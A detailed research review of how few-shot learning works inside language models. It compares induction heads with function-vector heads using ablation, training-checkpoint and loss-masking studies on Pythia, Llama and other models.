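One possible explanation is that the scores of Yang and colleagues miss indirect effects, since they capture only what a head's output does directly to the logits. An induction head could pass information to later heads that determine the label and still get a low learning score. Another is that averages hide a few exceptional heads. Even if a typical induction head contributes nothing to the choice of label, two or three of the strongest might contribute a lot, and those could be heads of both kinds.

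On classification tasks, the outputs of induction heads can also be used to build a task vector. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025), Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs of the top induction heads over 50 prompts, summed them, and added the result to the residual stream of Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues had built function vectors in the same way but from other heads. Yang and colleagues think such vectors work because they steer the model towards the right set of labels. If so, induction heads could yield a working task vector on these tasks without representing anything about the task beyond its set of labels.

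### What attention knockout disables

The attention knockout that Crosbie and Shutova used as further evidence for induction doesn't rule out the overlap between induction heads and FV heads, because it could disable FV heads too. FV heads attend mainly to the labels of the examples, and the knockout blocks that attention. A head that is both kinds could then neither copy a label nor gather the information it needs to represent the task, so both accounts predict the same drop in performance. This is an inference from how the two methods work, since Crosbie and Shutova didn't identify FV heads.

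Their results with more heads suggest that these heads contribute more than the blocked pattern. On the two-label word tasks with ten examples, removing 3% of Llama's heads lowered scores by 30 and 32 points, while blocking the pattern in the same heads lowered them by only 17 and 18. So more than two-fifths of the drop came from something that blocking the pattern left intact. In the 20-billion-parameter model, however, blocking the pattern did more damage than removing the heads.

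Crosbie and Shutova replaced each head's output with an average over ordinary English text, which erases both copying and task representation. Using the head's average over many prompts of the same task instead might separate the two. This would keep information about the task, including which kind of input gets "Foo", but remove anything specific to the current query. If accuracy held up, the heads would matter mainly because they represent the task. If it collapsed, they would matter because of something they do for each query, such as copying the matching label.

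Llama-3-8B also differs from the 12 later models in using grouped-query attention, where heads in the same group share keys and values. Crosbie and Shutova caution that induction heads may form differently in such a model. Every head in Yin and Steinhardt's models has its own keys and values, which is another reason an exclusion test in a model like Llama-3-8B would be informative.

### What the 2022 claim covered

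Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as falling loss, both in their abstract and before presenting their evidence. They offered their claim about large models as a hypothesis and called the overall case "relatively strong, though not conclusive". Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot results don't contradict any of this.

They also considered the case for induction heads stronger when the heads form than at the end of training. Their score stays near 0.4 nats after the heads form, but the model meanwhile gets better at predicting the 50th token, and gaining another 0.4 nats from a lower starting loss is probably harder. Other mechanisms might therefore take over some of the in-context learning later in training.

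It isn't surprising that readers applied the hypothesis in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" to few-shot prompts, because the paper invited that reading to some extent. It introduced in-context learning with translation, question-answering and arithmetic, said that loss correlates on average with performance on such tasks, and described repeating arbitrary sequences as a simple form of few-shot learning. One of its examples was a head that seemed to classify pairs of words.

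Yin and Steinhardt sometimes blur the distinction too. Their introduction cites Olsson and colleagues for the prevailing view that induction heads are the key mechanism of few-shot learning, although they separate the two meanings a page later. The 2022 ablations included models with MLPs and up to six layers, and the correlations covered models with up to 13 billion parameters, but Yin and Steinhardt describe the 2022 models as having one to three layers and no MLPs.

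Crosbie and Shutova tested whether the claim holds for few-shot accuracy instead of assuming that it does. Yin and Steinhardt question whether the drop in accuracy was due to induction, a criticism that is plausible but unproven for the tasks Crosbie and Shutova used.

### A reanalysis with public models

Olsson and colleagues studied models belonging to Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. Yin and Steinhardt used models that anyone can download from Hugging Face, although Llama 2 requires accepting a licence. For the seven Pythia models, they also used public checkpoints from training. They didn't rerun the 2022 experiments on Anthropic's models.

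Yin and Steinhardt computed induction scores with TransformerLens, an open-source library, and adapted Todd and colleagues' code and most of their tasks. They have published their own code and data, with separate scripts for few-shot accuracy and token loss, so other researchers can check the comparison much more easily than they could check the original one.

The later study also adds evidence about the 2022 hypothesis because it uses different models. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that, on the measure used in 2022, induction heads matter more than FV heads. This supports the claim as it was originally defined, but it doesn't establish that induction heads account for most of the fall in loss, because they were compared with only one other kind of head.

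## Does a high function vector score mean that a head helps the model answer?

The FV score is an average over many prompts and tasks, so a head with a high score could still make the right answer less likely on some of them. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in groups in 12 models and measured the net change in accuracy, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### Heads that oppose the right answer

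Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found two opposed groups among the heads that respond to the labels in the examples. "Writers" support the right answer, and "cancellers" suppress it. Wang studied Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B, which are also among the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied.

Each prompt has four examples and a query. An example consists of two digits from 0 to 7 and a label, A or B, which depends on a hidden rule. In the "hierarchical" task, the rule is one of four: the first digit is above 3, the second digit is above 3, the sum is above 7, or the digits are equal. In the "modular" task, the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Here is one of Wang's prompts:

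> 3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

The intended answer is A, because 6 and 3 add up to more than 7. But the examples also fit another of the four rules, in which A means that the second digit is above 3, and under that rule the answer is B. Four examples therefore don't always determine the answer, which may be one reason the intact models scored only 54.6% to 60.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

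To find candidate heads, Wang measured how much each head's output directly raises the logit of the right label relative to the wrong one. Wang then subtracted the average contribution with shuffled labels, which left the part that depends on how the examples pair inputs with labels. The candidates were the heads with a significant remainder and those with the largest raw contributions in either direction. This gave 20 to 30 candidates for each model and task.

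The next step used pairs of prompts with the same query but examples that follow different rules. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the first prompt's right label minus that of the other label. Wang ran the second prompt with one head's direct contribution to the answer taken from the first prompt, and computed

$$d_h = \text{average over pairs of } \frac{R_{\text{second, with head } h \text{ from first}} - R_{\text{second}}}{R_{\text{first}} - R_{\text{second}}}$$

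Suppose $R$ is 0.8 for the first prompt and −1.2 for the second, a difference of 2. A head that raises $R$ for the second prompt from −1.2 to −0.8 has an effect of 0.2, so it supports the answer that fits the first prompt's examples. A head that lowers it to −1.4 has an effect of −0.1 and opposes that answer. Heads with a statistically significant effect of at least 0.05 are writers, and those at −0.05 or below are cancellers.

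Wang then removed each group alone, and both together, on 500 new prompts per setting. The table shows the results of zero ablation, with changes in $R$ given in nats. A positive change favours the right answer.

| Task and model | Writers / cancellers | Change in R without writers | Without cancellers | Without both | Intact accuracy (%) | Accuracy without cancellers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
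| Hierarchical, 410M | 8 / 6 | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6 | 61.4 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 9 / 4 | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6 | 60.0 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 10 / 4 | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
| Modular, 410M | 8 / 3 | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Modular, 1B | 8 / 6 | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 11 / 4 | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2 | 59.8 |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In Pythia 410M on the hierarchical task, the two groups offset each other almost exactly. Removing either group alone changed the average of $R$ by at least a quarter of a nat, but removing all 14 heads left it almost unchanged.

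### How solid are the two groups?

With mean ablation, removing writers still lowered $R$ and removing cancellers still raised it in every setting. However, the two effects no longer offset each other almost exactly in Pythia 410M, where removing both groups lowered $R$ by 0.17 nats.

The gains in accuracy are less reliable. With mean ablation, removing cancellers changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. The models also scored close to chance, and a gain of 2.4 points is only 12 more correct answers out of 500.

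Some of these gains could come from a change in the model's preference for one label. If all digit pairs and rules are equally common, the sum in the modular task fails the divisibility test about 71% of the time. A model that always gave the label for "not divisible" would therefore score 71%, and one that always gave the other label would score 29%. When Wang zero-ablated the writers in Pythia 1B, accuracy on this task fell from 54.6% to 31.2%, but with mean ablation it rose to 63.4%. We would expect this if the ablations pushed the model towards one label or the other. But if the prompts had equal numbers of both labels, 31.2% would mean that the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

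This problem affects the division into writers and cancellers less, because a constant preference for one label is the same in both prompts of a pair and so cancels out of $d_h$.

The suppression from cancellers depends on what they read at each position, so it isn't just a fixed bias. Cancellers attend less to the example labels than writers do, and more to the commas and spaces, but in 20 of 27 cases most of their direct contribution came from the examples and the query. Wang took the canceller with the most negative contribution in each setting, kept its attention weights, and shuffled the value vectors among the tokens. This removed between 52% and 83% of the negative contribution.

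### The same heads on other tasks

The groups kept their roles when Wang applied them from one rule task to the other, but not always when the task involved words. Removing the hierarchical task's cancellers from Pythia 410M lowered the logit of the right antonym by 1.56 nats, so the group supported the right answer on that task. On country-capital prompts, removing it raised the right answer's logit slightly.

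One head in layer 11 of Pythia 410M was the strongest canceller on both rule tasks. But removing it lowered the correct antonym's logit by 0.07 nats and had almost no effect on the capitals task. Whether a head is a writer or a canceller therefore depends on the task.

This matters for the FV score because researchers average it over tasks, so a head can score high even if it does harm on some of them. For example, a hypothetical head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.06 on nine tasks and lowers it by 0.04 on a tenth would have an average score of 0.05, about as high as the top head in GPT-J.

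### What a group ablation can hide

Of the full set of 14 heads in Pythia 410M, eight supported the right answer on the hierarchical task and six opposed it. Removing all 14 together had little net effect, which can happen even when the individual effects are large. The result for a group therefore doesn't show how important each head is.

Under zero ablation, the effects of the two groups on $R$ roughly added up, to within 0.09 nats, but their effects on accuracy did not. In Pythia 410M on the modular task, removing the writers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing the cancellers raised it by 3.4. Removing both raised it by 8.4, even though the average of $R$ fell. Accuracy changes only on prompts where the preferred label changes, while the average of $R$ also reflects large changes on prompts where the label stays the same.

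Yin and Steinhardt found that removing FV heads caused a large drop in accuracy. Effects that cancel out can't explain that drop, so some of those heads must support the right answer. If others oppose it, the drop understates how much the supporting heads contribute. In the larger models, removing induction heads while keeping the top FV heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Opposing effects among the induction heads could in principle be canceling out here, but there is no direct evidence of this. Checking would require measuring each head's effect separately, including its sign.

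The sign of a head's effect matters as well as its size. Wang also ranked heads by the size of their individual ablation effect, ignoring its sign. On the hierarchical task, the top 20 heads in the three models included 9 of the 14 cancellers and only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular task, they included 16 of 27 writers and 1 of 13 cancellers. Adler and colleagues' ranking for finding function vector heads also ignores sign, so a head could rank high on it by opposing the right answer.

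### Are the cancellers FV heads?

Wang calls the heads "candidate function-vector heads" but acknowledges that the selection method differs from the standard FV score. A head whose average output lowers the probability of the right answer in shuffled prompts gets a negative FV score, so it won't appear near the top of the list. Wang's screening deliberately included heads with effects in either direction, so some cancellers may have low or negative FV scores.

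The lists also differ in length. Yin and Steinhardt's top 2% contains only three heads in Pythia 1B and eight in each of the other two models, while Wang's groups contain 11 to 15 heads in total. Most of the heads Wang classified in Pythia 1B therefore can't be FV heads by the earlier definition.

Finally, $d_h$ measures only a head's direct effect on the answer. Function vectors seem to work largely through later layers, and the FV score includes those indirect effects. Wang's ablations of groups of heads also include them, and they confirmed the direction of the effect for each group, though not for each head.

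Both studies used the same three models, so comparing their lists of heads should be easy. Until someone does, Wang's result is good evidence that heads that respond to the examples can oppose the right answer, but only suggestive evidence that the heads with the highest FV scores do so. The models are also small, and both rule tasks use the same format, with only digits and two labels.

### How single examples contribute

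The standard function vector averages over prompts, so it also hides what happens within one prompt. Wang and colleagues (a different Wang) approximated each prompt's function vector by a weighted sum of vectors from its single examples,

$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the vector from example $i$. The weights depend on the position of the example and are the same for all prompts in a batch. This makes the fit harder than it would be with separate weights for each prompt.

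The study covered six models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and used prompts with 3, 5 or 10 examples. Five of the ten tasks were ordinary, such as naming capitals. The other five mixed clear and ambiguous examples. For instance, "let: let" fits both forming the past tense and copying the word, while "make: made" fits only the past tense.

The close match for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model (a cosine similarity of at least 0.925) looks less impressive compared with one of the controls. When Wang and colleagues combined a prompt's vector with example vectors from other prompts, the similarity was often still about 0.80 to 0.85. Much of the vector must therefore be common to all prompts for the same task, which helps explain why averaging over prompts works. The correct examples still fit clearly better, and scrambling the directions of the example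 vectors reduced the similarity to nearly zero.

The examples contribute unequally. In five-example prompts for the ambiguous past-tense task, where the second and fourth examples were the clear ones, the fitted weights were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01. The last example contributed almost nothing, even though FV heads tend to give more weight to recent examples.

This selection depends on information passing between the examples. When Wang and colleagues blocked attention between examples in ten-example prompts with three clear examples, the FV heads put 32% of their attention on those three, about what an even split would give. In the intact model, those three examples received 61%.

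To test whether this shift in attention improves the function vector, they restored the exchange of information separately for where the heads attend (queries and keys) and for what the heads pass on (values). They then added the resulting vector to a prompt with no examples and measured the model's accuracy on the task. On the ambiguous tasks, restoring the queries and keys added at least five points on average in 146 of 180 configurations, and restoring the values did so in 56. On ordinary tasks, neither restoration added five points in 48 of 90 configurations.

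The reported accuracy is the best found across many layers and multipliers, which in some models went up to 30 times the original vector. It is therefore the most a vector can achieve and may overstate the vector's effect in normal use. But the experiments do show that an FV head can carry a strong signal about the task when the examples are clear and a weak or misleading one when they are ambiguous.

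### The same concept in another format

A function vector for antonyms could represent the idea of opposites in general, or only in one kind of prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this with seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals, and causes and their effects. It presented each concept in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

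They selected heads by their FV scores averaged over all three formats, summed the heads' outputs for each prompt, and compared the resulting vectors. The vectors grouped mainly by format. For the same concept, vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to zero). Open questions call for a word and multiple choice for a letter, but the vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answer was also a word.

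A steering experiment shows that the vectors also contain information about the language and format of the questions they came from. The prompt gave three antonym pairs, then two translations from English to French, then the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave the French translation a higher probability than the antonym "sweet", which got only 2%. Adding an antonym vector from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions mainly raised the probability of the beginnings of French antonyms, and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised that of the opening bracket that comes before an answer letter.

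Todd and colleagues had found that function vectors transfer to prompts with other layouts. The results are compatible, because changing the language or switching from open questions to multiple choice alters a prompt more than a new layout does.

Vectors with near-zero similarity can still have something in common. Suppose that two vectors contain the same concept part, of length 1, and that each adds its own format part, of length 3. If all three parts are at right angles, the vectors' cosine similarity is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, although they represent the concept identically. Opiełka and colleagues found some evidence for such a shared part when they moved single heads' average outputs between formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, the best head's average output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to open English questions by 0.23. In the other direction, the largest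 increase from a single head was only 0.02.

### Heads that represent the concept but don't restore the task

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs stay similar when the format changes. For each head, they compared its outputs for every pair of prompts and measured how closely their similarity tracked whether the prompts shared a concept. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and called the results concept vectors.

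These heads are in similar layers to the FV heads, but they are mostly different heads. The top five on the two lists had no head in common in any of the four models. The lists still overlap more than chance would predict. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 100 on each list had 28 heads in common, while two random lists of 100 would share about ten.

Concept vectors had more consistent effects. On the "salty" prompt, the vectors from all three formats raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points. But concept vectors were generally weaker than function vectors when the formats matched, and they did very little in prompts with no examples. They seem to strengthen a concept that the prompt already contains.

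A head can thus represent a concept consistently without being able to restore the task by itself. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may detect the concept while FV heads carry out the task, or that the concept-vector heads may be a backup. Their experiments don't distinguish these possibilities. Removing the concept-vector heads while leaving the examples intact would be a more direct test.

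Which heads count as FV heads also depends on how the prompt conveys the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* compared worked examples with written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the two methods shared only four to seven of their top 20 heads. Adding the function vectors from both methods usually worked better than adding either alone, although in some models adding one of them twice worked about as well.

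### What "FV heads drive few-shot learning" can mean

The claim that FV heads drive few-shot learning is best understood as applying to the heads as a group. Removing the heads with the highest FV scores lowers average accuracy across a set of tasks more than removing other groups of the same size. None of the results here contradicts this finding.

The claim doesn't imply that every head in the group helps with every task. Testing that would require removing each head with the examples intact and recording, for each task, whether the right answer becomes more or less likely. Wang ran a similar test on a different selection of heads.

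If FV heads drive few-shot learning, they seem to do so by carrying information from a particular prompt to the answer rather than by holding the model's general idea of the task. Their output depends on which examples are clear and on the language and format of the prompt, and other heads represent the concept more consistently. Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot accuracy depends on FV heads can be right even if the model has no single representation of the task.

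## Do function vector heads develop out of induction heads?

Some function vector (FV) heads probably develop out of induction heads, in the sense that the same head has a high induction score early in training and a high FV score later. Yin and Steinhardt found this pattern when they tracked the heads of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through training. Their data can't show whether a model needs induction heads to develop FV heads.

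### Scores during training

At eight checkpoints of each model, Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy, the average induction score of the top 2% of induction heads, and the average FV score of the top 2% of FV heads.

Pythia models train for 143,000 steps, at about 2.1 million tokens per step. Induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through, and then levelled off or fell slightly. FV scores started to rise around step 16,000, about 11% of the way through, and kept rising slowly until the end of training. Induction scores rose before FV scores in all seven models.

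The length of the gap between the two heads' appearance is less certain than their order. The paper describes FV heads as appearing "substantially later" than induction heads, but one of its figure captions describes their scores as rising "slightly later". Because the eight checkpoints are spread over 143,000 steps, either rise could have started well before it became visible. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints of each model, so a finer analysis is possible.

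It is also unclear whether the top 2% of heads were chosen at each checkpoint or only once, from the finished model. If they were chosen only once, the early averages would leave out any head whose FV score was fairly high at first and later fell.

### What raises accuracy before FV scores rise?

Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, and it kept improving gradually. For roughly 15,000 steps, accuracy rose while FV scores stayed low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contribute to the initial rise and FV heads to the later improvement.

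This is plausible for tasks whose answers stand in the prompt, but only three of the 19 evaluation tasks are of that kind.

The model's growing general knowledge could explain some of the early rise in accuracy. At step 1,000, the model has seen less than 1% of its training text and is still learning which city belongs to which country. Learning such facts will increase its raw accuracy even if it gets no better at using the examples. Measuring accuracy without examples at each checkpoint would show how much of the rise this explains.

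The model may also learn to narrow down the possible answers before it can choose between them. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, saw this in small transformers that had to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt had two labelled images and a query, with labels from a set of five. Before induction heads formed, accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while because the models had learned to pick one of the two labels in the prompt. Guessing among all five would have given 20%.

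The direct test would be to ablate each kind of head at checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in the finished models.

### Following single heads

Yin and Steinhardt then plotted the scores of individual heads that were in the top 2% at the end of training. Many of the final FV heads had high induction scores early on, comparable to those of heads that ended as induction heads. The induction scores of these FV heads then gradually fell while their FV scores rose. The heads that ended as induction heads had low FV scores throughout.

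The paper's summaries of this result seem to contradict each other. According to the introduction, "many induction heads *evolve* into FV heads", but according to the section on training, there are "no instances of induction heads that develop significant FV capabilities". Both can be right if "induction head" means a head with a high induction score early in training in the first statement and at the end of training in the second. A head that lost its high induction score along the way would count only under the first definition.

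Even on this reading, the second statement has at least one exception. Eight models have more than three heads on each list, and five of them have at least one head on both lists at the end of training. Only four of the eight are not Pythia models, so at least one Pythia model must end training with an induction head that is also an FV head.

The paper doesn't report how many heads changed. Its abstract refers to "many" FV heads and its table of findings to "some". The top 2% amounts to about 63 FV heads across the seven models, and some of these had low induction scores throughout training.

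Yin and Steinhardt also stress that heads change only from induction to FV. This is less informative than it sounds, because FV scores were low in every model when induction heads formed. No head could have started as a strong FV head and then turned into an induction head at that stage. A change from FV to induction could only have happened late in training, when induction scores had levelled off.

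### Two conjectures

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations, both as conjectures. In the conference version's abstract, they "speculate" from their findings that induction helps models learn the FV mechanism.

They favor the conjecture that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. Copying is simple, so the model learns it first. Some of the heads that copy then develop the FV mechanism, which works better on few-shot tasks and gradually replaces copying. This would explain how individual heads change during training, why FV heads appear later, and why removing induction heads from a finished model has little effect.

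The small effect of the ablation is only weak support for the conjecture, though. It shows that the finished model can do without most of its induction heads, which would also be true if they had never helped form FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt also cite the greater depth of FV heads as a sign that these heads do something more complex, but the difference in depth is small and statistically clear in very few models. They acknowledge that the conjecture doesn't fully explain the FV heads that never had high induction scores.

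Alternatively, FV heads may combine induction with some other mechanism. A head that seems to switch from induction to the other mechanism would then be doing both. It could still copy, but its induction score would fall because its attention has to serve several purposes. This would also explain why induction and FV scores are correlated across heads.

Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads without significant induction scores still greatly lowers few-shot accuracy. If the combination of FV and induction behaviour were what mattered, they argue, these heads should have less effect. But their ablation excluded only the FV heads in the top 2% by induction score, and many of the other FV heads also rank high for induction. Those heads may still perform some induction, though their ranks don't show how much, because most heads have very low induction scores. A stricter test would remove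 only FV heads whose induction scores are near zero.

A third possibility, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that induction heads and FV heads both rely on the same earlier heads. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads. FV heads attend mainly to the example labels, and information about the preceding token (a colon, say) would help them find those labels. A head that receives this information could first learn to copy and later learn to represent the task, without the copying having helped. This is an inference, but it fits the trajectories as well as the other two explanations.

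### What a falling induction score means

To judge whether FV heads grow out of induction heads, it helps to know whether losing a high induction score is typical of future FV heads or common among heads in general. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found that it is common. Xu tested every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters, at ten checkpoints per model. Yin and Steinhardt also studied Pythia 1B.

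The heads that showed induction when the behaviour first formed only partly overlapped with those that showed it at the end. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, was between 0.29 and 0.33. For example, if ten heads showed induction early, six showed it at the end, and four were in both groups, the overlap would be 4/12, or 0.33.

Xu traced early induction heads that later stopped performing induction. Some became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token of the text. Ablating these heads showed that they no longer contributed to induction. Others became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token that followed that copy. Ablating these heads still impaired induction, despite their lower induction scores, because finding the earlier copy is one of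 the steps in the process.

Xu didn't measure FV scores, so some of the heads that lost their induction behaviour may also have become FV heads. But the result means the trajectories of FV heads need a control group. If a third of all heads in the same layers had an early peak in induction score, finding one in many FV heads would be less remarkable. Yin and Steinhardt compare FV heads only with the final induction heads, which were selected for having kept their scores.

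Attention sinks may produce some of the apparent change from induction to FV. Xu counted 14 sinks among Pythia 1B's 128 heads at step 3,000, 38 at step 10,000 and 74 at the end, so sinks were spreading when FV scores began to rise. Xu measured induction on random tokens, as did Yin and Steinhardt. Random tokens contain no labels for an FV head to attend to, so it might put its attention on the first token by default. That would lower its induction score even if its behaviour in few-shot prompts had hardly changed. Nobody appears to have checked this, but it would only require recording where the same heads attend in random tokens and in few-shot prompts.

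### Why an FV score can rise late

A head's FV score could rise even if the head itself hasn't changed, because the score measures the head's effect on the model's answer, which also depends on everything between the head and that answer. The following two explanations are inferences from the definition of the score, not findings.

A head's FV score could rise because later layers learn to use its output. Suppose that a head already writes a usable representation of "name the capital" at step 5,000, but later layers don't yet respond to it. Its FV score would be close to zero. If those layers learned to respond by step 30,000, the score would rise and the head would appear to have become an FV head, even though the head itself had not changed.

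The other possibility is that the model learns the answers. If it hasn't learned that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, no representation of the task can make "Cairo" likely. FV scores should then rise as the model learns more facts and vocabulary, even if its heads had represented the tasks all along.

To separate these from a real change in the head, a researcher could train a simple classifier at each checkpoint to identify the task from the head's output. If the classifier succeeded long before the FV score rose, the head would have carried the task information early, and the rest of the network would have learned to use it later. The tasks would need similar inputs, because the classifier could otherwise rely on differences that the model never uses, such as the kind of words in the prompt.

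### How the parts of an induction head come together

In a study of how induction heads form, Singh and colleagues intervened during training and showed that the usefulness of one component can depend on when others develop. Their method, clamping, fixes part of the network's computation at the ideal result from the start of training while the rest learns normally. They call analyses of ordinary checkpoints merely correlational, a limitation that also applies to Yin and Steinhardt's trajectories.

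The transformers had two layers and no MLPs. Clamping showed that the previous-token head, the induction head's matching, and its copying have to develop together.

When the model had to learn all three parts (previous-token, matching and copying), the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, because each part brings little benefit until the others work. The loss fell smoothly when only copying was left to learn, and more smoothly than usual when only matching was left. With the previous-token part supplied, the sudden drop took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

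The timing also depended on the task. More classes of image delayed the matching part, and more labels delayed the copying part.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a similar process mathematically. Their model sees $N$ pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training changes only 19 independent quantities, however large the model is. In experiments, three of these were enough to form an induction head:

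- $\alpha$ is how strongly each label attends to the item before it, in the first layer.
- $\beta$ is how strongly the query attends to the label whose item matches, in the second layer.
- $\gamma$ is how strongly the model outputs the label it has retrieved.

The proof about timing considers only these three and counts each as having emerged when it reaches 1/2. They always emerge in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$, and for long lists the times grow as

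$$T_\gamma \propto N, \qquad T_\beta \propto N^2, \qquad T_\alpha \propto N^2$$

so doubling a long list roughly quadruples the time until the induction head is complete.

The model learns in order from the output back to the input. Even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the list, which includes the right label, so the model first learns to output that average. Attending to the right place then improves the output, so the second layer learns to do that. The first layer gets a strong training signal only after this. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that the query always concerns the last pair, so the exact rates may not carry over to language models. But it gives a concrete case where an early component develops only once later ones can use its output, and something similar could hold for FV heads.

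### What in the training text produces induction heads?

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked when induction heads appear in models trained on ordinary text. They fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including six from the Pythia family. If each training step uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, induction scores begin their steep rise after about

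$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

steps. Model size made no significant difference. Pythia uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which gives about 390 steps. This is compatible with induction heads being visible around step 1,000, since the formula marks the start of the rise. (It isn't an independent prediction, because the fit included Pythia models.)

All seven models that Yin and Steinhardt tracked use the same batch size and sequence length, so induction heads should appear at about the same step in each. The agreement among the seven is therefore weak evidence about models trained with other settings.

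According to the formula, induction heads form earlier when sequences are longer, but Muşat and colleagues found that longer lists delay them. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study and explain that length has several effects. Longer sequences of ordinary text give the model more tokens per step and more repeated phrases to learn from, but they also make the right earlier token harder to find. In the minimal model of Muşat and colleagues, every step already averages over all possible data, so a longer list only makes the right token harder to find.

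The frequency and the reliability of repetition both turned out to matter. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D A B C E D F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second B, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

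Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying the frequency and reliability of repeated token pairs. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, although 9% of the tokens begin a repeated pair in both cases. Models seem to learn copying only when it is usually right.

### Testing whether induction comes first for a reason

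Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see how this affects FV heads. The clamping method of Singh and colleagues shows that such interventions are feasible, at least in small models. But they also found that each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task when it was the only one active during training, though more slowly. A language model would probably replace missing induction heads in the same way, so the intervention would have to stop every head from copying, not just a few.

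The experiment would also need to control for general damage to the model. A model that can't copy predicts ordinary text less well, and its FV heads might form late only because it learns everything late. Comparing the models at equal loss on tokens that don't repeat earlier text would help.

Changing the training text may be easier. Aoyama and colleagues found that when fewer passages contained repeated pairs of tokens, induction heads became weaker but didn't clearly form later. One could train several models this way to see whether their FV heads also become weaker, or discourage copying throughout training. If strong FV heads still formed, early induction would be a common route to them but not a necessary one.

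## Can few-shot learning develop when training discourages copying?

Few-shot learning can develop when training discourages copying, at least for tasks whose answers the model has to produce itself. Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying during training, and on most such tasks their models did about as well as normally trained ones, or better. They released the study in November 2025 and have since revised and retitled it.

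*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. Such an ablation therefore can't show whether few-shot learning can develop when training discourages copying.

### Taking away the reward for copying

The method, called HAPAX, leaves the text and the architecture alone and changes which tokens count towards the training loss. A token stops counting if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the context, because an induction head could then have predicted it. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\ell_t$ the loss there, training minimises (up to a scaling factor)

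$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t m_t\,\ell_t, \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_{s-1} = x_{t-1} \text{ and } x_s = x_t \text{ for some } s < t \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the sentence "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", with one token per word, only the second "cat" is excluded from the training loss, because "the cat" has occurred before. It stays in the model's input. The later copies of "the" still count towards the loss because each follows a word that hasn't appeared before. "Ran" also counts, because an induction head would have predicted "saw".

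HAPAX therefore penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. Wherever the loss still counts, any token that followed the current one earlier in the context is wrong, so a model can lower its loss by learning to rule those tokens out. This affects the interpretation of several of the results.

HAPAX training excludes 31.7% of the tokens in the training data from the loss. Şahin and colleagues trained a normal model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, for 19,900 steps on the Pile. They followed the published Pythia recipe, so each model saw about 42 billion tokens, or 14% of a full Pythia run. They later trained a pair with 2.8 billion parameters on 52.4 billion tokens.

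Losing almost a third of the training signal could harm a model regardless of which tokens it came from, so a control model was trained without the loss on randomly chosen tokens. At step 5,000, the normal model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time and the control 93.5%, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The choice of tokens must therefore have suppressed copying.

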